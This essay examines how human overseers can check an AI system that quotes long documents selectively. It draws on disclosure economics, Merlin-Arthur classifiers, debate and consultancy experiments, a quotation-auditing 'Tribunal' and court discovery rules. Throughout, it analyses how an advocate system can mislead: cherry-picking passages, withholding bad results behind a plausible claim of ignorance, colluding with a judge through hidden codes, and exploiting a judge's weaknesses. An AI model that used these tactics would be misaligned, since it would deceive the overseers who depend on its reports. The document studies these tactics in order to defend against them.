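The three quoted passes raise the probability that the pump is safe from 50% to 50.3%. An overseer who mistook them for a random sample would put it at 77%, although the pump may have failed the other seven tests. A full report showing three passes and seven failures would favour "unsafe" by about 4,900 to 1.

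The overseer can learn more by demanding more passes:

| Passes demanded | Safe pumps that can show them | Unsafe pumps that can show them | Odds in favour of "safe" if the system shows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 98.8% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 83.4% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 7 | 98.7% | 38.2% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 8 | 93.0% | 16.7% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 9 | 73.6% | 4.6% | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.6% | 58 to 1 |

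Nine quoted passes are strong evidence that a pump is safe, even though an advocate chose them, because few unsafe pumps have nine. But requiring nine passes would reject the 26% of safe pumps that have fewer, and requiring all ten would reject 65% of safe pumps.

The calculation also depends on knowing that there were ten tests. If the laboratory ran twenty, an unsafe pump would pass at least nine of them 94% of the time, and the odds would be about 1.06 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. The overseer should therefore get the number of tests from a source the system didn't select, such as the test plan.

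### Why silence can give everything away

Under some conditions, the overseer can get full disclosure without demanding it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with a seller of boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller is allowed to say nothing or be vague, but not to lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even without competitors.

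The same reasoning works on the pump report. Suppose the system may either show the whole report or withhold it, and the overseer at first treats a withheld report as no evidence either way. A system with eight or more passes will show its report, because eight passes alone favour "safe" by 1.6 to 1. Once the overseer realises this, a withheld report must have seven passes or fewer, and the odds move against the pump:

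| Reports still withheld | Odds if the system withholds the report | Best report in the group | Odds if the system shows that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 passes | 12 to 1 for "unsafe" | 7 passes | 3.7 to 1 for "unsafe" |
| 0 to 6 passes | 48 to 1 for "unsafe" | 6 passes | 22 to 1 for "unsafe" |
| 0 to 5 passes | 224 to 1 for "unsafe" | 5 passes | 135 to 1 for "unsafe" |

In each row, the system with the best withheld report would do better to show it. The remaining group then looks worse, so the system with the next-best report would do better to show its report too. This continues until only a system with no passes has nothing to gain by showing its report. Economists call this unravelling. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University slides, that it can't stop halfway because the average of a group is always below its best member.

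Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version for a seller with N pieces of data who can report each one precisely, vaguely or not at all. The seller can always reveal everything, so whatever they report must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full truth would. If some reports left a better opinion, buyers would be too optimistic on average, but buyers who understand the seller's strategy are right on average. Every report must therefore leave the buyer with the same opinion as the full truth would.

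Both proofs assume that the buyer knows which subjects the seller has information on. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A string search can confirm each quotation an AI system gives, but not that the system has left no others out.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can read only k of the N pieces. The seller then shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This assumption is nearly useless with passes and failures, since no result is better than a pass, so the overseer can infer little about the other tests from three chosen passes. It is more useful with measurements. If the system quotes the three longest times that the pump ran without overheating, and the shortest of these is 70 hours, the overseer can conclude that the pump overheated within 70 hours in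 all the other tests. An overseer with little time to read should therefore ask for measured values instead of pass/fail results.

### When the system may have nothing to show

Company managers often keep quiet about forecasts that would move the share price, even when publishing them wouldn't help a competitor. Dye (1985) set out to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, the manager has no information with some probability p, and an uninformed manager can't prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell an uninformed manager from one with bad news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without being identified.

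Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI system never found the pump report, whether or not the pump is safe. If the system shows reports with eight or more passes and withholds the rest, the overseer should read silence as follows:

odds of "safe" = [p + (1 − p) × P(7 passes or fewer | safe)] / [p + (1 − p) × P(7 passes or fewer | unsafe)]

= (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.070) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.833) ≈ 0.30

Silence now favours "unsafe" by only 3.4 to 1. A report with seven passes would favour it by 3.7 to 1, so the system gains by withholding that report, and unravelling stops. Silence about a pump that failed all ten tests also favours "unsafe" by only 3.4 to 1, although the pump's report would favour it by a million to one.

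A much smaller chance of ignorance is enough to hide bad results. If p is 1%, the system can still withhold every report with five passes or fewer, and silence favours "unsafe" by 32 to 1. Smith shows that the point at which managers start to disclose rises with p, so they can hide more when ignorance is a more believable excuse.

When an AI system quotes a long document but omits a relevant passage, it may plausibly have failed to retrieve that page, or have read it without recognizing its relevance. The overseer knows that the document exists, but not what the system found in it.

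Disclosure can also be incomplete if it is costly. In models from the early 1980s that Smith describes, managers pay a fixed cost c to disclose information, so they withhold it unless disclosing it is worth at least c more to them than silence. A limit on the number or length of quotations has a similar effect, because every unfavourable passage the system includes takes up space it could use for a favourable one.

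Real managers disclose more bad news than these models predict, possibly because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for openness. An AI system has a comparable reason to disclose only if someone checks for omissions later and penalises them. The models assume a speaker who cares only about getting a favourable decision this one time, so they describe the worst case better than they describe the typical system.

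### What an opponent adds

Suppose a second AI system has read the same report, argues for rejecting the pump, and may also quote three results. If it can quote three failures, the two sets of quotations together favour "unsafe" by about 12 to 1. If it can't, the pump passed at least eight tests, which favours "safe" by 5.6 to 1. The first system's three passes are still almost worthless as evidence on their own, so nearly all the evidence comes from whether the second system can quote three failures.

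If neither side had a limit on how much it could quote, one would quote every pass and the other every failure. The overseer would then have the full report and wouldn't need to know in advance how many tests there were.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine how much competition of this kind helps a decision maker. A decision maker who knows the subject and the parties' motives, and reasons carefully about both, may not need a second party, as in Grossman's apples example. Competition can't generally make up for a lack of that knowledge or skill, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce how much the decision maker has to know or work out. This would be valuable in overseeing a more capable AI system, since the overseer usually has too little of both knowledge and skill.

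According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition for full disclosure in Milgrom and Roberts's model is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Even two systems arguing for opposite answers can fail to meet this condition, because they can share an interest in hiding something. Suppose two manufacturers each use an AI system to argue that their own pump is better, and both pumps were tested on a faulty rig. A sentence about the fault would discredit both sets of results, so neither system would quote it.

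The opponent must also find the omitted passage, understand why it matters and have room to quote it. If both sides are copies of one model, they may overlook the same passage.

### Choosing what to check

An overseer may have time to read only one part of a document carefully. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out which part to read when the speaker knows everything and always wants a "yes". In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker whose average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one of those employers.

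Suppose each performance is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the employer wants to hire if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the employer always checks the first job and hires when the score is at least 1/2, the decision is wrong 1/4 of the time. The employer does better to let the worker choose the job but set a higher bar of 2/3. The mistakes then fall into three groups:

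- workers who show a first score of at least 2/3 but whose total is below 1 (probability 1/18)
- workers who do the same with the second score (1/18)
- workers whose total is at least 1 but who have no score of 2/3 to show (1/18)

The total is 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. As with the nine passes, the higher threshold makes up for letting an interested party choose the evidence.

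The proof rests on the L-principle. Suppose the employer wants only workers who did well in both jobs, and consider three candidates: one who did well in both, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. After hearing a candidate's statement, the employer can check only one job. Whichever job the employer checks after the good candidate's statement, the candidate who did well only in that job could have made the same statement and passed. The employer can avoid this only by rejecting the good candidate too. So for any rule, the probabilities of a mistake about these three candidates add up to at least 1.

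A high bar doesn't suit every claim. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. One witness's account can't show a contradiction, however striking it is. The judge should require the lawyer to state what both witnesses said, then question one at random and accept the claim only if that witness's account matches the lawyer's version. If each witness could have given any of three equally likely accounts, the judge is wrong 1/6 of the time with this rule and at least 2/9 of the time with any rule that doesn't use chance.

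An overseer checking quotations should demand one very strong passage when the claim is about a total or an average. When the claim is about how several passages fit together, the overseer should demand a full list and then check entries at random. For example, before opening any test results, the overseer could require the system to name the nine tests it says the pump passed. If the pump passed only six of those nine, three random checks would expose at least one false entry 76% of the time.

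In their work on human reviewers, Zhang and colleagues add that each additional check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the system may answer badly or the reviewer may make a mistake. The reviewer should therefore decide in advance how many checks a claim must pass, weighing the risk of accepting a false claim against the risk of rejecting a true one.

### Testing a judge with a deceptive selector

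The calculations so far require the probability of each piece of evidence if the answer is true and if it is false, such as the 0.9 and 0.6 for the pump. Nobody has these probabilities for the sentences of an ordinary report. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, avoid needing them by measuring how often a deceptive selector of evidence succeeds.

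The setup has three programs, called Arthur, Merlin and Morgana. Arthur has to classify an input, such as an image, after seeing only a small part of it. Merlin picks a part that should lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana picks one that should lead it to a wrong class. Neither can alter the input. Arthur isn't told which of them picked the part, and may answer "don't know".

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code. Suppose the images show either boats or islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would get every image right, although neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. With Morgana in the game, the code fails because she can show the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur can then no longer trust either patch, and Merlin has to show part of the boat.

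If developers train an AI system and a judge model together, the two could develop a code, such as quoting the first page of a document for "yes" and the last page for "no", and high accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative Merlin's choices are by their precision, which is the probability that another random input containing the same part belongs to the same class. Their guarantee is a minimum for the average precision:

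precision ≥ 1 − e − r × s / (1 − e + r × s / B), where r = κ / α

Here e is how often Arthur fails to give the right class when Merlin picks the evidence, and s is how often Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong one. Each is taken for the class where it is higher. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. Anyone can measure these three on test cases with known answers. The other two quantities, κ and α, are harder to determine.

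The first, κ, accounts for a quirk of some datasets. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with two classes of seven images. In the first class, six images show one fish each and the seventh shows six fruits. In the second, six images show one fruit each and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two crowded images. Arthur therefore looks reliable, but each fish appears once in each class, so he can't infer the class from seeing one. In this example κ is 6.

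The second, α, compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs where a convincing part exists. If Morgana searches poorly, α is small, and a low rate of deception may only mean that she failed to find the parts that would have worked.

Suppose the classes are equally large, Arthur fails with Merlin 5% of the time, and Morgana succeeds 2% of the time. If r is 1, the formula guarantees a precision of 93%. If r is 10, it guarantees 78%. If r is 100, it guarantees only 27%, which is lower than the 50% an uninformative part would have.

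Wäldchen and colleagues can't calculate κ for real data. They prove only that it is at most the number of different parts Merlin could choose from one input. A document of 1,000 sentences has 1,000 one-sentence quotations and about 166 million sets of three sentences, so this limit is far too high to be useful. They assume that κ and 1/α are moderate, and conjecture that a misleading set of features would be hard for Merlin to find even where one exists. A follow-up, *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023), supports the conjecture by showing that the search is hard in the worst case, but notes that it may be easy in typical cases.

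The researchers tested the idea on census records. They trained Arthur and Merlin to accept only men, let Merlin show one entry from each record, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin learned a code, showing education for men and working hours for women. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. With a heavier penalty, Merlin hid the sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

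The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from those records. When they restored these entries, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex, because both correlate with sex. The method stops Merlin and Arthur from using a private code, but it doesn't show whether an informative entry is a fair reason for a decision.

On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum, which fits the assumptions about κ and α. But the test used small images with two possible answers, so it provides little evidence about long documents.

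### Which assumptions hold for a long document

| Assumption | Result that needs it | Does it hold when an AI system quotes a long document? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker can't forge evidence | All of them | Yes, if a program requires an exact match with a saved copy |
| The judge knows which evidence the speaker has | Unravelling | No. The judge may know how long the document is, but not which passages bear on the question or whether the system noticed them |
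| The judge can take in everything the speaker shows | Unravelling | No, since the overseer uses quotations to avoid reading everything |
| The judge knows which answer the speaker wants | Unravelling | Yes in debate and consultancy, but often not in ordinary use |
| For every possible truth, some party wants it known | Full disclosure through competition | Usually in debate, unless both sides gain by hiding the same passage |
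| The deceptive selector searches about as well as the honest one | Merlin–Arthur guarantee | Probably, if both are copies of one model. Not if the deployed system is stronger than the one in the test |
| The test cases resemble the real ones, and each has one of two known answers | Merlin–Arthur guarantee | Only for routine yes-or-no questions |

The first row is weaker than it looks, because an exact quotation can still mislead out of context. In the economic models, hard evidence is more like a whole sentence with its speaker, date and surrounding text than a string of words alone.

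People also seem bad at resisting deceptive selection. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, where agents quoted single sentences to promote right or wrong answers, e would be about 25% and s about 31%. The questions had more than two options, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly, but with these values it would ensure a precision of only 46% even if r were 1.

The overseer's uncertainty about what the system found is the hardest of these problems to remove. One approach is to make the system state that it has quoted every passage that counts against its answer, and to have a second system search for one it left out. Finding one proves the statement false, but doesn't show whether the first system hid the passage or missed it. If the developer penalises only deliberate omissions, the system can therefore still use Dye's excuse and claim not to have seen the passage. Penalising every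 omission during training would remove most of the benefit of that excuse, but it would also penalise honest mistakes, and a system might respond by quoting far more than the overseer can read.

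## Debates and hearings in which both sides must quote

An opponent can expose a selective quotation by quoting what it left out. Suppose one AI system argues that the pump is safe and quotes "After a repair it passed the heat test once". A second system, arguing the opposite, can quote "It failed its heat test twice" and the committee's conclusion. A program can confirm that all three quotations are in the report, and the overseer learns about the failures without reading the report or thinking of the right question.

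The pixel game by Irving and colleagues works the same way. Two agents reveal parts of an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier. An agent that wants the classifier to mistake the digit for another can reveal pixels that both digits would have, but its opponent can then reveal a pixel that only the right digit would have.

Sentences are harder to judge than pixels because the reader has to interpret them. Perez and colleagues built agents that could only select sentences from a passage. With no opponent quoting in reply, one well-chosen sentence roughly doubled the share of people who picked a given wrong answer. Later experiments added an opponent and let both sides write arguments.

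### Short debates that did not help

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and included one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer, so they had good reason to make wrong answers convincing.

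The judges had 90 seconds with the story. With the story alone, they answered between 62.5% and 70.2% of the questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Their accuracy was between 72.3% and 74.0% when they also saw the quotations for both answers, and between 67.7% and 71.7% when they saw the arguments as well. The quotations helped, but the arguments had no clear effect. Judges who said they read the quotations did better than those who said they didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

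Some of the benefit may have come from letting judges click on a quotation to go straight to that place in the story and read the sentences around it. An overseer who can't open the source wouldn't get this help.

The writers never saw each other's work, so nobody could point out a weak quotation. One question was what showed that a space pilot was humble. The wrong answer was the pilot's behaviour at a banquet in his honour, and the writer defending it quoted a sentence saying that the pilot would have preferred a more tangible reward than a gold watch. The quotation was genuine, but it hardly showed humility.

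Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a second round in which the writers could answer each other (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

### Debates between people over a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judge completely, recruited most of their debaters from a university debating team, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to end the debate. They also left out questions that one or two sentences of the story would answer.

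A debater could write 750 characters per turn, and up to 250 of these could be quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. One round could therefore reveal about 1.8% of an average story. In consultancy, the single expert had twice the space, so the judge could see as much text per round as in a debate. The judge gave a probability for each answer and earned a score of

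score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who gave the right answer a probability of 50% and stopped at once would score −1. One who reached 90% after two extra rounds would score about −0.25. Judges therefore had a reason to ask for more evidence, but only while they expected to learn from it.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the consultancies started months after the debates, with a partly different group of people. Checks that partly controlled for this supported the result.

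Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the source. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, while consultants revealed 5.8%. A consultant can quote at length and still avoid the passage that matters. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed fewer quotations because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

An opponent who quotes badly helps the judge much less. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than the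 right one (74%).

### Debates between models over a hidden story

Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with stronger AI debaters. They used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens and gave each question two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the transcript but not the story. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, while a consultant had 300 words. At each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive.

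The program that checked the debaters' quotations ignored capital letters and punctuation, which matters little in fiction. Each debater was instructed to point out when its opponent offered no direct quotation, so making an unsupported claim put a debater at a disadvantage.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

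The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions, except the 60% figure, which comes from a separate set of 24 questions. Asking the debaters questions between rounds didn't make the judges more accurate. Their confidence was informative, though. An overseer who kept only judgements with at least 75% confidence would have retained 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

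As the models became more persuasive, the model judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In a consultancy, the only expert can use its skill to choose misleading passages. In a debate, greater skill also helps the honest side find passages that show how those quotes mislead, and the honest side gained more from it than the dishonest side. This is some of the best evidence for requiring an opponent, because future systems will probably be more persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. However, it comes from one kind of task and from models whose training had encouraged honesty.

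Debate can help a judge even when the debaters don't reply to each other. In the experiment that *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, the two debaters never saw each other's arguments, but each tried to anticipate what the other would quote. After training, the judge was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a judge that saw only the question and the two answers.

### Why judges still chose wrong answers

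Both teams that worked with human judges read the incorrect judgements and labelled their causes. A judgement could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Michael and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
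| The honest side made poor use of the evidence | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| The honest side did not answer its opponent properly | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| The judge missed clear evidence or a clear argument | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |

The percentages for the human debaters are based on only about 25 errors in each protocol, but the results of both studies are in the same direction. In consultancy, the most common problem was selective quotation. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and the judge's questions didn't bring out the passages that contradicted it. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it.

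The most common problem in the debates was that the honest debater chose quotations badly, often failing to quote a passage in the story that proved the right answer or disproved an opponent's claim. Honest AI debaters also wasted turns by repeating earlier quotations. Developers who want better debates should therefore improve how well debaters search the source. Some answers were also hard to demonstrate with any quotation, which contributed to 26% of the errors in the AI debates.

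The judge can also end a debate too soon. In debates between people, a quarter of the wrong judgements came after a single round, before either side could answer the other's quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round after the first and whenever the judge changes their mind.

### Quotations alone, arguments alone, or both

A smaller test by Khan and colleagues isolates the effect of quotation, unlike these comparisons between debate and consultancy, in which the experts could always quote. They ran debates and consultancies in which the experts could give only quotations, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as the experts and the judge. In both protocols, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone.

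Arguments alone did poorly because an expert defending a wrong answer can invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell. Khan and colleagues consider verified evidence so important that they limit their conclusions about debate to cases where debaters can provide it.

More surprisingly, adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate. Arguments of any kind seem to help the wrong side more, probably because the right answer usually has a passage that clearly supports it without explanation, whereas an expert defending the wrong answer has to explain why an ambiguous passage supports it. For example, "After a repair it passed the heat test once" is weak evidence that a pump is safe, but it sounds stronger after a paragraph on how the repair removed the fault.

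This may also be why quotations alone helped in consultancy, where there is no opponent to quote in reply. As with the ten pump tests, an advocate's evidence is informative if the wrong side could rarely produce it. In a story, a convincing passage for a wrong answer may be hard to find.

There are several reasons not to conclude that overseers should ban arguments:

- The judge was a language model, and people may react differently. The short debates with human judges do point the same way, since quotations alone did slightly better there than quotations with arguments.
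- The experts normally had a word limit. If the same limit applied in all three versions, leaving out the arguments made room for more quotations, and the judge may have done better simply by seeing more of the story.
- The judge only had to choose between two given answers. If the question is open, someone has to state an answer and explain how the quotations support it.

Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find transcripts that include them more natural to read. As a compromise, an overseer could read both sides' quotations and write down a provisional answer before reading the arguments. If an argument then changed the overseer's mind, the overseer would know which one to check.

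The model judges also sometimes accepted quotations that the program had marked as unverified, even though they were instructed not to. Removing such quotations therefore seems safer than showing them with a warning.

### When the judge can already see the evidence

Some evidence supports Kenton and colleagues' objection to experiments that hide a text. When they tested debate on mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, its advantage over consultancy was smaller than when a text was hidden. Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten standard tests with nothing hidden, using GPT-4 for the debaters and the judge. Debate beat ordinary ways of prompting a single model on only one test, TruthfulQA.

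The objection doesn't count against quotation in the cases quotation suits best, because an overseer who hasn't read 300 reports is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story. But the objection does make the 88% figure a poor guide to cases in which the overseer has the evidence but can't understand it.

Consultancy is also easy to beat because the researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. A deployed system may be wrong less often, and may not try to hide the evidence against its wrong answers. Debate's 10-point advantage in both experiments with human judges therefore measures protection against a dishonest expert rather than the likely gain in ordinary use.

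*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided both problems. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and had no detectable effect for the other two.

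The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. A useful critic gave the judge something specific, such as an input on which the program would fail. The judge can test such an input without trusting the critic, much as it can check a quotation in a dispute about a text. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge checked far less after the critic spoke and treated the disagreement as one more opinion. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. With only five pairs, the conditions for success are still a hypothesis.

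Other recent experiments rely on argument rather than quotations from a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Human judges chose the correct statement of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 507 participants across all their experiments also had no source to consult.

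The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall may be due to chance. The results were more encouraging in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, human or model. The most accurate judges, at 78.5%, were models that imitated particular people and heard debaters who knew whom the models were imitating.

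Carro and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained debaters to persuade a weaker model judge. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Requiring exact quotation would prevent them from inventing evidence, but they could still learn which genuine passages mislead a particular judge.

### A hearing with checked quotations

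Pavlíček and colleagues went further than a debate with a fact-checking procedure they call a Tribunal, in which models propose and assess quotations but a program decides the verdict by fixed rules.

In a hearing on a claim such as "The pump is safe for continuous use", a model called the Advocate reads the evidence and quotes passages from it, stating whether they support or refute the claim. A Challenger reads the same evidence without seeing the Advocate's reply, and quotes counter-evidence or missing qualifications. The program rejects any quotation that isn't in the passage it cites. An Auditor then reads the remaining quotations along with the evidence, but doesn't know who proposed them or what they were meant to show.

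If the Advocate offers "After a repair it passed the heat test once" as support, and the Auditor finds that the quotation neither supports nor refutes the claim, the program rejects it. If the Challenger offers the committee's conclusion as a refutation and the Auditor independently agrees, the program admits it. With one admitted refutation and no admitted support, the verdict is "refuted", and the Tribunal issues a certificate that lists the admitted quotations. If the program admits nothing, the Tribunal abstains.

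The Auditor gives its rating without seeing anyone else's, because a model that sees another rating tends to move its own towards it, even when told to ignore it. A person checking quotations could take a similar precaution by deciding what a passage shows before learning which side quoted it.

The researchers tested the procedure on 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. Of these, 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. For most claims, the models received eight short passages, some containing the relevant evidence and the rest written for other claims. The table compares four ways of using the same small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. An abstention counts as a verdict of "not enough information".

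| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority vote of five readings by the same judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| One judge, with certificates replacing its verdicts | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal did worst alone because it abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge was right on 63 of those. When it issued a certificate, it was right 78% of the time, and this figure ranged from 77% to 81% across six versions of the Tribunal with different models. The certificates were hardly more reliable than an ordinary verdict. Without quoting or auditing anything, the single 9B judge was right in 75% of the cases it decided, and a 27B judge from the same family in 81%.

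Using certificates to correct the judge gave nine more correct verdicts, and asking the judge five times gave ten more. For accuracy alone, an overseer has no clear reason to prefer the Tribunal. In the six versions, certificates also replaced between 3.8% and 5.1% of the judge's correct verdicts with wrong ones.

These results fit the objection about hidden texts. The passages for each claim averaged about 2,500 characters, roughly a page, and every judge could read all of them. An opponent is most useful when it finds something the judge would otherwise miss, which was less likely with so little to read. The study also didn't test the Tribunal without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed.

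### Abstention and the choice of auditor

The Auditor abstained mostly because it found that the quotations neither supported nor refuted the claim. It was sometimes stricter than the fact-checkers. For example, one claim named two men and said they had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B Auditor accepted the claim, while two larger Auditors did not. The larger Auditors' decision was defensible under the strict definition of support, but the fact-checkers had labelled the claim as supported.

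The program's rules caused other abstentions. One claim said that tourism made up 24% of Kenya's economy, and three passages gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version, both proposers quoted all three figures and the Auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The program still rejected them, because one of its rules required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison. Three of the single judges got this claim right, but all six versions of the Tribunal abstained.

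The choice of Auditor mattered much more than the choice of proposers. Swapping the 9B and 27B models as proposers changed whether the verdict was correct for 8% to 10% of claims, about the same as the effect of shuffling the passages and taking a vote with a single judge. Swapping them as Auditor changed it for 19% to 20%. The larger Auditor was more reluctant to accept support but no more accurate. An overseer who can test only one model carefully should therefore test the one that reads the quotations, using evidence like that in the real task.

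Using an Auditor from a different developer didn't make the errors more independent either. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Having different companies' models check each other may therefore offer less protection than it seems.

The researchers also ran the hearings with the relevant evidence removed, when the right response would usually be to abstain. The 9B Tribunal still issued 38 certificates, and the single 9B judge reached 43 verdicts. With a 27B Auditor, the Tribunal issued 25 certificates. Most of the verdicts matched the fact-checkers' labels, so some of the supposedly unrelated passages may have been relevant. Others were irrelevant, such as one about the prank website React 365. Both proposers quoted that passage as evidence against the claim about vegans, so neither defended the claim. The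 27B Auditor rejected that evidence.

A certificate does give the overseer a short list of quotations to check, which five votes don't. Nobody has yet measured how much that list helps. Pavlíček and colleagues scored only the verdicts, and they point out that a correct verdict can rest on a bad reason. In an earlier trial with real web pages, certificates corrected three of the judge's mistakes, but the researchers read the reasoning behind them and found it unsound in two cases.

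## Rules courts use against selective quotation and omission

In American civil lawsuits, a party often holds documents that would hurt its own case. If a buyer sues a pump manufacturer, for example, the manufacturer has the test reports, and its lawyers choose which lines to quote. In federal court, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (below, the Civil Rules) govern what each side must hand over before trial, and the Federal Rules of Evidence (the Evidence Rules) govern what each side may show the judge and jury.

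### Discovery, from request to sanction

Discovery is the pretrial stage in which each side gets evidence from the other. It begins with a request, such as one for all records of heat tests on the pump. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 34*, a guide to the rule on documents, explains that the request must describe the items with "reasonable particularity" and that the other side has 30 days to respond. Since 2015, a party that objects must also state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection.

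The manufacturer then searches its files, often with keywords or a program trained to recognise relevant documents, and produces what it finds. It has to produce whole documents, so the buyer sees the failed tests as well as the later pass. Under the rule text in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, it must either hand over documents as it normally keeps them or label them to match the request, so it can't shuffle them to hide how they fit together. Lawyers also customarily stamp a serial number, called a Bates number, on every page. Anyone can then find the page a quotation came from, and a gap in the numbers shows that someone removed a page after the stamping.

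A party may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but it must claim the privilege and describe what it is withholding. Most parties do this in a privilege log, which lists the withheld documents and the reasons for withholding them, though the rules don't require a log (Arnold & Porter, *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here*, 2025). The log lets the opposing party challenge the withholding of a document it can't read. Amendments adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), in force since December 1, 2025, require the parties to address early in the case when and how they will describe withheld documents.

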